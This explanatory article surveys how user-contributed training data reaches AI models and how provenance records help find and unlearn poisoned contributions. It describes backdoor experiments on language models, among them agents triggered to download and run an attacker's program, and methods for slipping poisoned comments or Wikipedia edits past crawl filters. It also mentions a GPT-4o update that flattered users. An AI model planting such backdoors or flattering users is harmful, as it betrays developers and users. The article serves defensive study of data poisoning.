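# Tracking the provenance of user-contributed training data so that harmful contributions can be removed from a model

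## How users' contributions enter a trained model

In machine learning, provenance means a record of where a piece of training data came from, who supplied it and what happened to it before training. Developers of AI models need such records because they train on material from very many people, most of whom they never deal with directly, and some of that material proves harmful only after the model is finished. Developers would then like to find the harmful pieces and undo their effect without discarding the whole model. How far this is possible often depends on the records made when the data arrived.

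Below, a record is one unit of training data, such as a document, a conversation, a rating or a labeled image. A contributor is the person, account or device that supplied it.

### Four routes from users to training data

Most training text comes from the public internet. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which 76.1 percent comes from web pages and 6.9 percent from code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The developer gets this material through a crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, rather than from the people who wrote it. The host site has a record of the contributor, at least as an account, and on Wikipedia and GitHub anyone can look up which account made a change. The developer usually ends up with much less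 information. *Manacá-1B* (2026), on a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained partly on Wikipedia, describes a corpus stored with its source, a language tag for each document and a quality score so that others can audit the mix, but none of these identifies the person who contributed the text.

Chatbot users supply data more directly, through their conversations and their ratings of answers. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window because its written policies did not mention the practice. On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on what individual users type into Copilot, its coding assistant, and what they receive from it, unless they opt out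 (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026).

On this route, the company initially knows who the contributor is, because the chat normally belongs to an account. It then removes that link to protect privacy. When a user rates a Claude conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, separates the feedback from the user ID before using it. King and colleagues found that Microsoft told its users it removes names, phone numbers and account identifiers before training. The text itself may still identify its author: they cite reporters who identified at least one person from chats that contract workers were reviewing for Meta. The link to the account is also not always fully removed. GitHub commits to de-identifying data only "when possible", and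 promises that a user's opt-out choice will stay attached to any data it shares with affiliates for training, which suggests that some link to the account remains when the data is shared.

Paid workers and volunteers contribute judgments by comparing two answers, scoring a reply or labeling an image, and the developer trains the model to agree with those judgments. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training from such preferences, professional workforces produce this data for the most popular language models. A vendor then tends to hold the workers' names. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which a labeling platform hired 3,603 people in five countries. The data was meant to be untraceable to individuals, but the paper still reports that the median worker completed 26 conversations and the busiest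 249, since counting them requires only a stable code for each worker, with no name attached.

Public datasets differ in how much they reveal about individual raters. HelpSteer2, a widely used collection of ratings, at first gave only the mean score of five annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that its makers later added the individual scores. These still had no annotator codes, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) had to use a score's position in the list as a stand-in for the person when estimating each rater's reliability. MultiPref, a comparable dataset, has real codes. The difference matters greatly to anyone looking for a hostile rater, because an odd score that disappears in a mean is visible among separate scores, and a rater code would lead to everything else that person submitted.

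The last route is federated learning, in which devices or institutions, called clients, compute updates to a model on their own data and send only the updates to a server. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google does this on Android phones, for example for a phone keyboard. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network check in with the server, which picks a few hundred of them, sends each the current model, and averages the updates they return. Google wanted the phones to take part anonymously, so the server checks that a device and its software are genuine but not who owns the device. Only the phone ever holds the link between a person and the data. The server writes nothing about a round to permanent storage until it has combined the updates, so no log of individual updates exists. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic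 method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, it cannot inspect individual updates even during the round.

Google has since changed the design for its keyboard, Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload the training data itself, encrypted. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, and they do so inside protected server hardware. The staff who run the training can see which uploads go into each round but cannot read them, and the decryption keys expire after a set time. The system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger Olmo 3 model has about three thousand times as many, so for now this approach matters more for keyboards than for chatbots.

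### From a Wikipedia edit to the weights

When a volunteer changes a sentence in a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia saves the new version and records the account and the time in the page's public history.

Developers generally don't collect that history. They download a dump, a file that holds the text of every page as it stood on a certain date. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a large dataset of openly licensed text, describes dumps that include the talk pages where editors argue over changes, but the dataset uses only the most recent version of each page. Each article is one continuous text, in which the volunteer's sentence is mixed with those of everyone else who worked on the page. The date of the dump also determines which changes are included. The Wikipedia text in *Olmo 3* comes from March 2023, so it would include the volunteer's change if another editor undid it a day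 after the dump, but not if the change had already been undone.

Filtering comes next. For Olmo 3, software stripped the formatting codes from the Wikipedia pages and dropped every page of 25 words or fewer, mainly to remove templates and faulty files. Rules of this kind depend only on the text, not on who wrote it.

Deduplication removes repeated text, and at web scale it removes most of what the crawler collected. *Olmo 3* reports three passes over its web pages. Comparing hashes (short codes that are the same for identical texts) cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A search for near-copies left 9.8 billion, keeping the most recently crawled page from each group, and a last pass deleted long passages that recurred across the collection. The report describes these passes only for web pages, not for the Wikipedia dump, but many websites copy Wikipedia, so the volunteer's sentence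 can enter a second time through a web page, and the crawl date then determines which copy survives. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the same institute, also reports removing paragraphs that appeared on many pages, and gives as an example the byline under all articles by one author.

The developer then decides how much of each source to use. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 3.69 billion tokens to the Olmo 3 pool and 2.51 billion to the final mix, so an edit could pass every filter and still be in the roughly one third of that text that was left out. The text that was included made up only 0.04 percent of the mix, but it could still do harm, because a small number of records can be enough to plant a behavior.

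Tokenization turns the article into a list of whole numbers, one for each word or fragment. Packing then fits these numbers into sequences of equal length, since a model reads a fixed number of tokens at a time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that joins documents end to end, puts a marker after each, and cuts the result into sequences of 16K tokens. The software also labels the document boundaries so that the model does not read across them. Other developers skip this step. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) found no such setting in the released scripts for Olmo 3's main training stages, and describes the typical sequence as several short documents in a row or a slice from the middle of a long one. The volunteer's article may end up next to a recipe and half a software manual, usually with no record of who wrote it.

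Training itself is a long series of small corrections. The model predicts each next token in a batch of sequences, the software measures the errors, and it shifts all the weights (the model's parameters) slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. In its simplest form one step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xᵢ for one of the B sequences in the batch, ℓ for the error on that sequence, ∇ℓ for the change in the weights that would raise the error fastest, and η for the size of the step. For the larger Olmo 3 model a batch held about 8 million tokens, and 5.5 trillion tokens of training came to well over half a million steps.

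The formula shows why the finished weights contain no list of sources. Each step adds up the contributions of all the sequences in the batch and keeps only the total. No one can subtract the volunteer's share later, because each correction depends on the current weights, which already carry the effect of all earlier steps. Without the volunteer's edit, every later step would have been slightly different. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, name this dependence as one of the main obstacles to removing data from a model, together with the randomness of training, which means that two runs on the same data can produce different weights. A model may sometimes repeat a sentence it has memorized, but the weights do not record whose sentence it was. Any list of sources has to exist outside the model, in files that the developer chose to keep.

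### Terms for harm and repair

The examples in this table all concern one imaginary case, a shop that trains a chatbot on its customers' conversations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Making or altering training records to give the model a behavior its developer does not want | Someone submits 400 conversations written to make the chatbot recommend a fraudulent seller. |
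| Backdoor | A planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger | The chatbot recommends the seller only to customers who use one chosen phrase. |
| Data attribution | Estimating which training records caused a given behavior | An engineer ranks the stored conversations by how much each contributed to the recommendation. |
| Forget set | The list of training records whose effect the developer wants to remove | The engineer puts 500 conversations on the list. |
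| Recall | The share of poisoned records that the developer finds | The list contains 300 of the 400 poisoned conversations, a recall of 75 percent. |
| Precision | The share of flagged records that really are poisoned | Of the 500 conversations on the list 300 are poisoned, a precision of 60 percent. |
| Unlearning | Changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the forget set had never been in the training data | The shop retrains the chatbot without the 500 conversations. |

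Wang and colleagues put the aim of unlearning into a formula. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, M = A(D) the trained model and Dₑ the forget set. An unlearning procedure U should then satisfy

U(M, D, Dₑ) ≃ A(D \ Dₑ)

so that the repaired model matches one trained from the start on everything except Dₑ. Unlearning is exact when retraining guarantees the match and approximate when the developer settles for something cheaper that comes close. The forget set is an input to the procedure. The formula takes for granted that somebody has already drawn up the list, and for data from thousands or millions of strangers that may well be the harder half of the job.

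### Three reasons to remove a contribution

How a developer compiles the list depends on why it wants the data removed. For hostile data, it starts from a bad behavior. When customers complain that the chatbot sends them to a fraudulent seller, the shop doesn't yet know which records are responsible or who the attacker is. Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that access controls and encryption do not stop poisoned training data, so ways of filtering the data itself are needed. The developer has to trace the behavior to the records that caused it, then trace those records to whoever supplied them. Identifying the contributor is useful because they may have supplied other poisoned records that attribution missed, as in the shop's case, where 100 of the 400 are still in the data.

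Harmful data can also come from people who meant well. A volunteer copies a drug dose from an outdated leaflet, or a rater misunderstands the instructions. Wang and colleagues list outdated and incorrect data, along with privacy and security, as reasons for unlearning. Here too, the developer often starts from a wrong answer given by the model, but sometimes from an outside correction, such as a new edition of the leaflet. Identifying the contributor matters less, because a hundred unrelated people may have copied the same dose, and whatever else they wrote is probably fine. Removing all their work would make the removal less precise and gain little.

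A withdrawal starts with a known person who asks a company to delete their data, as privacy laws in the European Union and California allow. Nothing has to be wrong with the data or the model's behavior. The developer must find the person's records and trace them to the model, which it cannot do if it has cut the link between record and account. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat is permanently removed within 30 days unless the company has already separated it from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), deleting one's activity does not delete chats that human reviewers have already seen, because these are no longer connected to the account. Google keeps them for up to three years. Disconnecting the chats protects users' privacy from reviewers but also prevents users from having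 those chats deleted.

Deleting a user's data from storage, even completely, does not change models already trained on it. When a GitHub user opts out, the company stops collecting their data from that point on but makes no promise about models it has already trained. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has required three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete the algorithms along with the data. Such an order requires no forget set because the entire model is deleted.

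Any more selective removal depends on links to the records involved. Handling a withdrawal requires a link between the contributor and the record, correcting an innocent error requires one between the model's behavior and the record, and removing hostile data usually requires both. In each case, the developer also needs to know whether a given record was used to train a given model. Which of these links must exist before a developer can target a removal, and which can it reconstruct afterwards or do without?

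## How few contributions can change a model

The less hostile material an attack requires, the more a developer needs to be able to trace records to their contributors. If an attacker had to supply one percent of all training text, the developer might notice many similar pages without knowing who wrote any of them. Researchers have usually needed far less to plant a single behavior, from a few hundred to a few thousand records, and in most of their experiments extra clean data did not protect the model.

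### Pretraining text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training and uses mostly web text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model is an impractical amount to write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, at which the largest model saw over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained 72 models in all, including some smaller ones on half or double the usual amount of text. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the project with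 Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, called it the largest study of data poisoning to date.

The documents carried a simple backdoor: the model should write gibberish after a trigger. To measure success, the researchers compared the model's perplexity (a score for how unpredictable a text is) with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 100 poisoned documents the backdoor did not take hold. With 250 it did at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

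250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

and for the smallest 0.0035 percent. The extra clean text made no visible difference.

Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, but an attacker can do little with it except disrupt a service, so Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviors. They resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned records again mattered more than their share of the data. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training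 that turns a model into a safe assistant, or whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned documents.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned some of the pretraining data so that a trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests when the trigger was ordinary text of a kind that users' own requests may contain. The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, and the poisoned agents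 performed as well as clean ones on ordinary requests.

In single runs with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0 percent at the full dose to 0.8 percent at a tenth of it and 1.4 percent at a two-hundredth (2,500 documents). The smallest dose probably did better than the middle one by chance. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to take many more. However, an attacker who can reach thousands of users may be satisfied with a 1.4 percent success rate.

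### Count and share in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of selected examples, which often come from contractors or users. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor that makes an agent secretly make an extra call to an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

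The number of contributions needed also depends on the behavior. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on fine-tuned models, compares the behaviors that models can learn from ten poisoned examples. Models trained on poisoned answers containing a few years or places went on to use other years or places. When the answers contained people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the training examples. Long target texts were harder to plant than short ones.

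In at least one attack, success does depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a certain religion, country or politician and had it write short, harmless-looking answers. They removed every visible reference to the subject and trained other models on the remaining text, and those models picked up the preference. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 among 10,000. If the count decided the effect, the larger set should have had a stronger one. Perhaps the share matters because no single example shows the preference, so the model has to learn it from a faint tendency across the whole set, which clean answers weaken.

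Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a second model instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list contained the same user name. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the question contained the original name, and never otherwise. About 500 poisoned lists were enough to produce the effect.

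Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula as a possible explanation. Let n be the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The strength L of the backdoor, also from 0 to 1, is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

where a and c express how strongly training resists tying the behavior to the task (here, continuing a list) and to the trigger. The resistance c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the input. Without clean examples the last term is large and L stays near zero: task and trigger always occur together, and the model ties the behavior to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that explanation out. As their number grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With the paper's illustrative value of 1,500 for c, the limit is 0.77 for 5,000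 poisoned examples and 0.14 for 250. The formula does not explain why very large poisoned sets sometimes work without any clean data, and Clarke and colleagues list earlier experiments in which clean data did weaken an attack. Still, their result is awkward for a developer who wants to check one contributor's records by training a small model on them alone, since that test may find nothing.

### Votes from ordinary users

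A user who rates a chatbot's answers has less control than someone who writes training text, because the model writes the answers and the user only votes on them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what a hostile user could achieve using only requests and votes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10 percent of them rated by a simulated attacker. The attacker worded requests so that the model sometimes gave a false answer, and voted for that answer whenever it appeared.

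One of the false claims was about an animal that does not exist. The model chose this claim in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51 percent afterwards, or 65 percent if the attacker's requests had also included the question the attack targeted. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed at around 60 percent, so a routine check would not have revealed the change. The paper also reports success rates of 97 and 93 percent, but these come from an experiment in which the attacker could write training examples directly.

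Even with 10,000 rated answers, half of them poisoned, the model repeated the false claim in only 16 percent of its replies to open-ended questions. Insecure programming was easier to teach. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the unsafe pattern in 60 percent of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen a habit the model already has more easily than they can add a fact it would otherwise deny. With direct preference optimization, a widely used method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect shrank to 11 percent in multiple choice and 5 percent in open-ended replies. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main result, but it is far weaker.

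Dilution again gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned votes measurably affected the model's multiple-choice answers. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned votes with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline in 73 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent before the attack. A commercial chatbot may collect millions of votes, and no one has tested the attack at that scale or against a company's own safeguards. A company could limit how many votes from a single account enter training. It would have to apply the limit before separating votes from accounts, because afterwards 200 votes from one person would look like votes from 200 people.

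Votes can also do harm when nobody intends it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Within days, the company withdrew it and went back to the earlier version. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode as a risk of learning from user feedback. A list of contributors would have helped little, because the people who preferred pleasant answers had voted honestly and no small group of votes caused the problem.

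### Getting text into a crawl

An attacker who wants to poison pretraining has to get text into a collection that someone else assembles. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to do this. Some large datasets were only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the content anew. When a listed domain expired, an attacker could buy it and replace the content, though a stored hash of the original would reveal the change. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia just before a dump, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the edit. As Souly and colleagues recount, the 2023 paper estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens this way, equal to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, the open training corpus.

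Most training text comes from neither source, and developers filter it heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under an ordinary web page would reach a training set. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages and ran these through the filters that the Allen Institute for AI had published for Olmo 3. The probability is a product of three steps:

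P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not get through, because the software does not include it in the plain text it extracts.

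They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on such comments, written to make the models prefer one company to its competitor. With 0.1 percent of tokens poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favored company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning on clean conversations. Smaller models kept more of the effect. Hu and colleagues found instead that backdoors survived clean training better in larger models. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the opposite results is the backdoor's trigger. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to change the model's response, whereas a general preference can show up in any conversation about the two companies, so ordinary training may weaken it.

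In 2026 some people began to poison training data openly, as a protest against AI companies. A project called Poison Fountain offers material with logic errors and other bugs, intended to damage models whose developers collect it. Futurism wrote in January that it was unclear how many people would adopt the method and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. The Reddit group r/poison, founded the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article credits such groups with getting an AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary may have repeated false pages that the search engine had just retrieved, so it doesn't show that anyone changed a trained model. Neither campaign has a documented effect on a model's training.

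If the aim is to make models worse in general, a fixed number of pages will probably not do it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with a controlled share ε of corrupted tokens and compared them with matched clean models. The relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are positive numbers that vary with the size of the model and the length of training. Because the damage depends on the share, the same bad pages do less harm as the rest of the corpus grows. Protesters would have to keep pace with all the clean text that developers collect. A narrow backdoor would be much more within reach of a group with 46,000 followers.

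### Why filtering by proportion misses small attacks

A developer who judges data by the share of bad records will overlook an attack of a few hundred documents. If 250 of the 9.8 billion web pages in the deduplicated Olmo 3 collection were poisoned, a reviewer who read a million random pages would have about a one in forty chance of seeing any of them. Discarding every website with more than one percent suspicious-looking pages wouldn't catch the attack either, because an attacker can place one comment on each of 250 large sites.

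Checking every record is more thorough, but some poisoned records look harmless even to a reader who knows about the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of their attack and told it to remove suspicious examples. In another test, they had a model rewrite every answer. None of the eleven such defenses they tried reliably stopped the preference from spreading. Searching the training data for the unwanted output can also fail, because the output may not appear there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models of up to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training text. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. The method altered less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, but it requires knowing the model's design.

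When the content of harmful records doesn't identify them, their origin may still connect them. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the provenance of pretraining text as part of an agent's security. A label for the whole page or website is enough to lower its weight, but to trace one poisoned comment to the other 249, the developer needs to know which account posted each piece of text and when. Often that information never existed because the site didn't require a login, and a developer looking for hostile clients in federated learning may lack similar information. Even a complete record of accounts wouldn't link the comments if the attacker used a new account for each one.

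## How much of the harmful data must be found

The argument that provenance is a precondition for removing harmful data starts from the claim that a partial cleanup achieves little. If a developer removes only some of the poisoned records and retrains, the rest may plant the behavior again, so the forget set has to be nearly complete. Checking the content of each record often fails to find them all, but a developer who knows who supplied each record can extend a short list. Experiments support each part of this argument, although a short list is enough for some kinds of harm.

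### Retraining with some of the bad data left in

Research on unlearning usually takes a complete forget set for granted, even for attacks. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, assumes that the model's owner has already identified the poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, dropped that assumption. They let Sₘ stand for all the manipulated records and S_f for those the developer has identified, and measured how well repairs work at different values of

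α = |S_f| / |Sₘ|

which is the recall of the forget set. They assumed that S_f is a random sample of the manipulated records, as it would be if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the dataset, and that it contains no innocent records.

They tested two manipulations on image classifiers. For a simple backdoor, they added a small mark to some training images and relabeled them all as one class, so that the trained model assigned any image with the mark to that class. For label confusion, they took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped the labels on half the images in each. An attacker who controls whole web pages could plant the backdoor, while label confusion needs only a hostile annotator or badly written instructions. The main datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The researchers also tried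 the backdoor on PCam, a set of lymph node scans labeled for cancer.

When 1 percent of the CIFAR training images (500 images) were poisoned, retraining from scratch without the identified ones did not weaken the backdoor if α was below 80 percent. Even at 80 percent, the 100 poisoned images still in the data kept the backdoor working. The pattern was similar at a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent, and on the medical scans retraining also failed until the list contained most of the poisoned images. With label confusion, by contrast, the retrained model improved steadily as the list grew.

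*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains the contrast by regularity, meaning how much the corrupted records resemble one another. All images with a backdoor share the same mark and the same wrong label, so a model can learn the link from a few examples and apply it to every marked image it sees later. Randomly mislabeled images share no such pattern, so any left in the data mostly affect the model's predictions for those same images. Label confusion falls between these two cases.

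For a backdoor, then, the number of poisoned records left behind probably matters more than the share removed. If a model can absorb r poisoned records without learning the behavior, and the attacker supplied N, the developer needs a recall of at least

1 − r/N

In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. If r is 100, a developer would have to find 60 percent of the documents in an attack that used 250, 90 percent in one that used 1,000 and 99 percent in one that used 10,000. The true r will depend on the behavior and the model, and nobody knows it in advance. Still, the formula shows that an attacker can make the cleanup harder by supplying more documents than the attack needs.

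### A backdoor removed from a tenth of the records

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, did much better with a short list. Without retraining the model, it estimates how strongly the error on the forget set depends on each weight, divides this by the same estimate for the remaining data, and shrinks the weights for which the ratio is above a threshold. Given only 10 percent of the poisoned images, SSD removed the backdoor in less than 2 minutes, while retraining took 50. It also worked with short lists on the medical scans.

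The repair lowered the model's accuracy on unaffected images by almost 9 percentage points from 90.5 percent on CIFAR-10, and by about 3 points on CIFAR-100. The result also depended heavily on the choice of threshold and on how far SSD shrank the weights. On label confusion, the method failed completely, even with the full list. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason in the ratios, which were as high as about 800 for a few weights with the backdoor but below 200 for all weights with label confusion. A backdoor seems to depend on a small number of weights that SSD can find from a few examples, while the confusion between two classes is spread across the network.

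Since then, Schoepf and colleagues, and Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, 2026), have proposed other methods that can repair image classifiers when the developer has found only 10 percent of the corrupted data. So a near-complete list is not always necessary. But even these methods need some confirmed examples, and it is generous to assume that those examples are a random sample, because a real detector finds the records that are easiest to find. If an attacker has planted two backdoors and hidden one of them well, the list may contain no examples of the hidden one.

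### Incomplete lists and language models

Language-model experiments on incomplete lists have mostly dealt with unwanted knowledge, so their results are only a rough guide to backdoors. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. When their filtering before training missed even a few Spanish stories, the model became noticeably better at Spanish.

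They then tried reserving a small part of the network for Spanish. Stories labeled as Spanish could change only that part, which they set to zero after training. Much of what the model learned from unlabeled Spanish stories was also stored there. When 144 million tokens of Spanish text, a fifth of the total, were unlabeled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million. Its English was slightly worse than after filtering. This method makes unlabeled harmful data much less serious, but the developer must label a good part of the harmful data before training starts, so it can't repair a model after an unexpected attack. A hidden backdoor may also have too little in common with the labeled examples to be stored in the reserved part.

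Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied repair after training using a model that had memorized ten facts about each of 20 invented authors. They told an unlearning method to remove five of the ten. The model's average probability for the correct answers fell from over 0.99 to 0.31 for the five listed facts. For the other five it fell to 0.62, hardly lower than the 0.66 for facts about authors who were not targeted for removal. Forgetting did not spread from the listed facts to the omitted facts about the same person, which were affected only by the general damage to the model.

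Kim and colleagues also found that a forget set can be too large. When they added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for unrelated authors dropped to 0.41. This gives developers another reason to record which data went into which model. If a forget set includes an attacker's records from a later collection that the model never saw, including them may do harm without removing anything.

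### From one flagged record to the whole account

Filters that detect harmful data vary widely in how much of it they find. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares several filters on 19 poisoned datasets for models that work with both images and text. The best one found 98.4 percent of the poisoned records on average, while three others found 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 percent.

Ordinary cleaning of web text is little help in finding harmful data. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the standard filters for pretraining data let published poison through at nearly the same rate as matching clean text, with a difference of at most 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality classifier would keep 42.6 percent of the text from the protest project Poison Fountain, but only 11.2 percent of ordinary English web pages. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labeled examples of their hidden-preference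 attack, but it sorted records into five kinds with only about 30 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and of the finished model.

A developer could try to find the remaining poisoned records by their similarity to those already found, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known examples are few and the manipulation is subtle. The developer could instead use a contributor identifier, a stable code that links all records from one contributor even if they look nothing alike. The code need not reveal who the contributor is.

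Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 poisoned records and a detector finds each of them with a probability p of 10 percent. The developer then removes every account with at least one hit. If each of the attacker's accounts supplied k poisoned records, an account escapes only when the detector misses all k, so

expected recall = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 records per account, the expected recall is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. With 5 per account it is 41 percent, and with one each it stays at 10 percent. On average, about 5, 590 and 900 poisoned records remain, respectively. If 250 are enough for a backdoor, only the first cleanup would be likely to help. Its average of 5 is a little misleading, because the cleanup removes either all of an account's records or none of them. The developer has about a 90 percent chance of catching all 20 accounts, and otherwise at least 50 poisoned records remain.

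The formula assumes that the detector catches each record independently, which is optimistic. If an account posts 50 copies of one text, the detector will probably catch all of them or none, so recall stays at 10 percent however many copies there are. Some accounts' records can also be harder to detect than others'. Suppose the detector catches nothing from half of the accounts and 20 percent of the records from the other half. It still finds 10 percent of records overall, but with 50 records per account the expected recall is only about 50 percent.

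Removing whole accounts also removes honest records. Suppose the same dataset contains 10,000 honest accounts with 50 records each, and the detector wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, again independently. The attacker has 20 accounts with 50 poisoned records each.

| What the developer removes | Poisoned records removed, of 1,000 | Innocent records removed, of 500,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
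| Only the flagged records | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Every account with at least one hit | 995 | 24,400 | 4% |
| Every account with at least two hits | 966 | 590 | 62% |

Acting on a single hit would remove almost 5 percent of the honest data. Waiting for a second hit would lose very little recall and spare nearly all honest accounts, because two false alarms rarely fall on the same account. The right number of hits depends on the detector and the size of the account. The best filter in *TraceGuard* wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of clean records, and at that rate the one-hit rule would remove 94 percent of the honest accounts in the example. Even at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a volunteer with 5,000 good records would almost certainly get a false alarm, so for large accounts the developer should look at the share of records flagged as well as the number.

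Achieving high recall without contributor identifiers can also mean discarding harmless data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that found 98 percent of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant removing over 8 percent of the training data.

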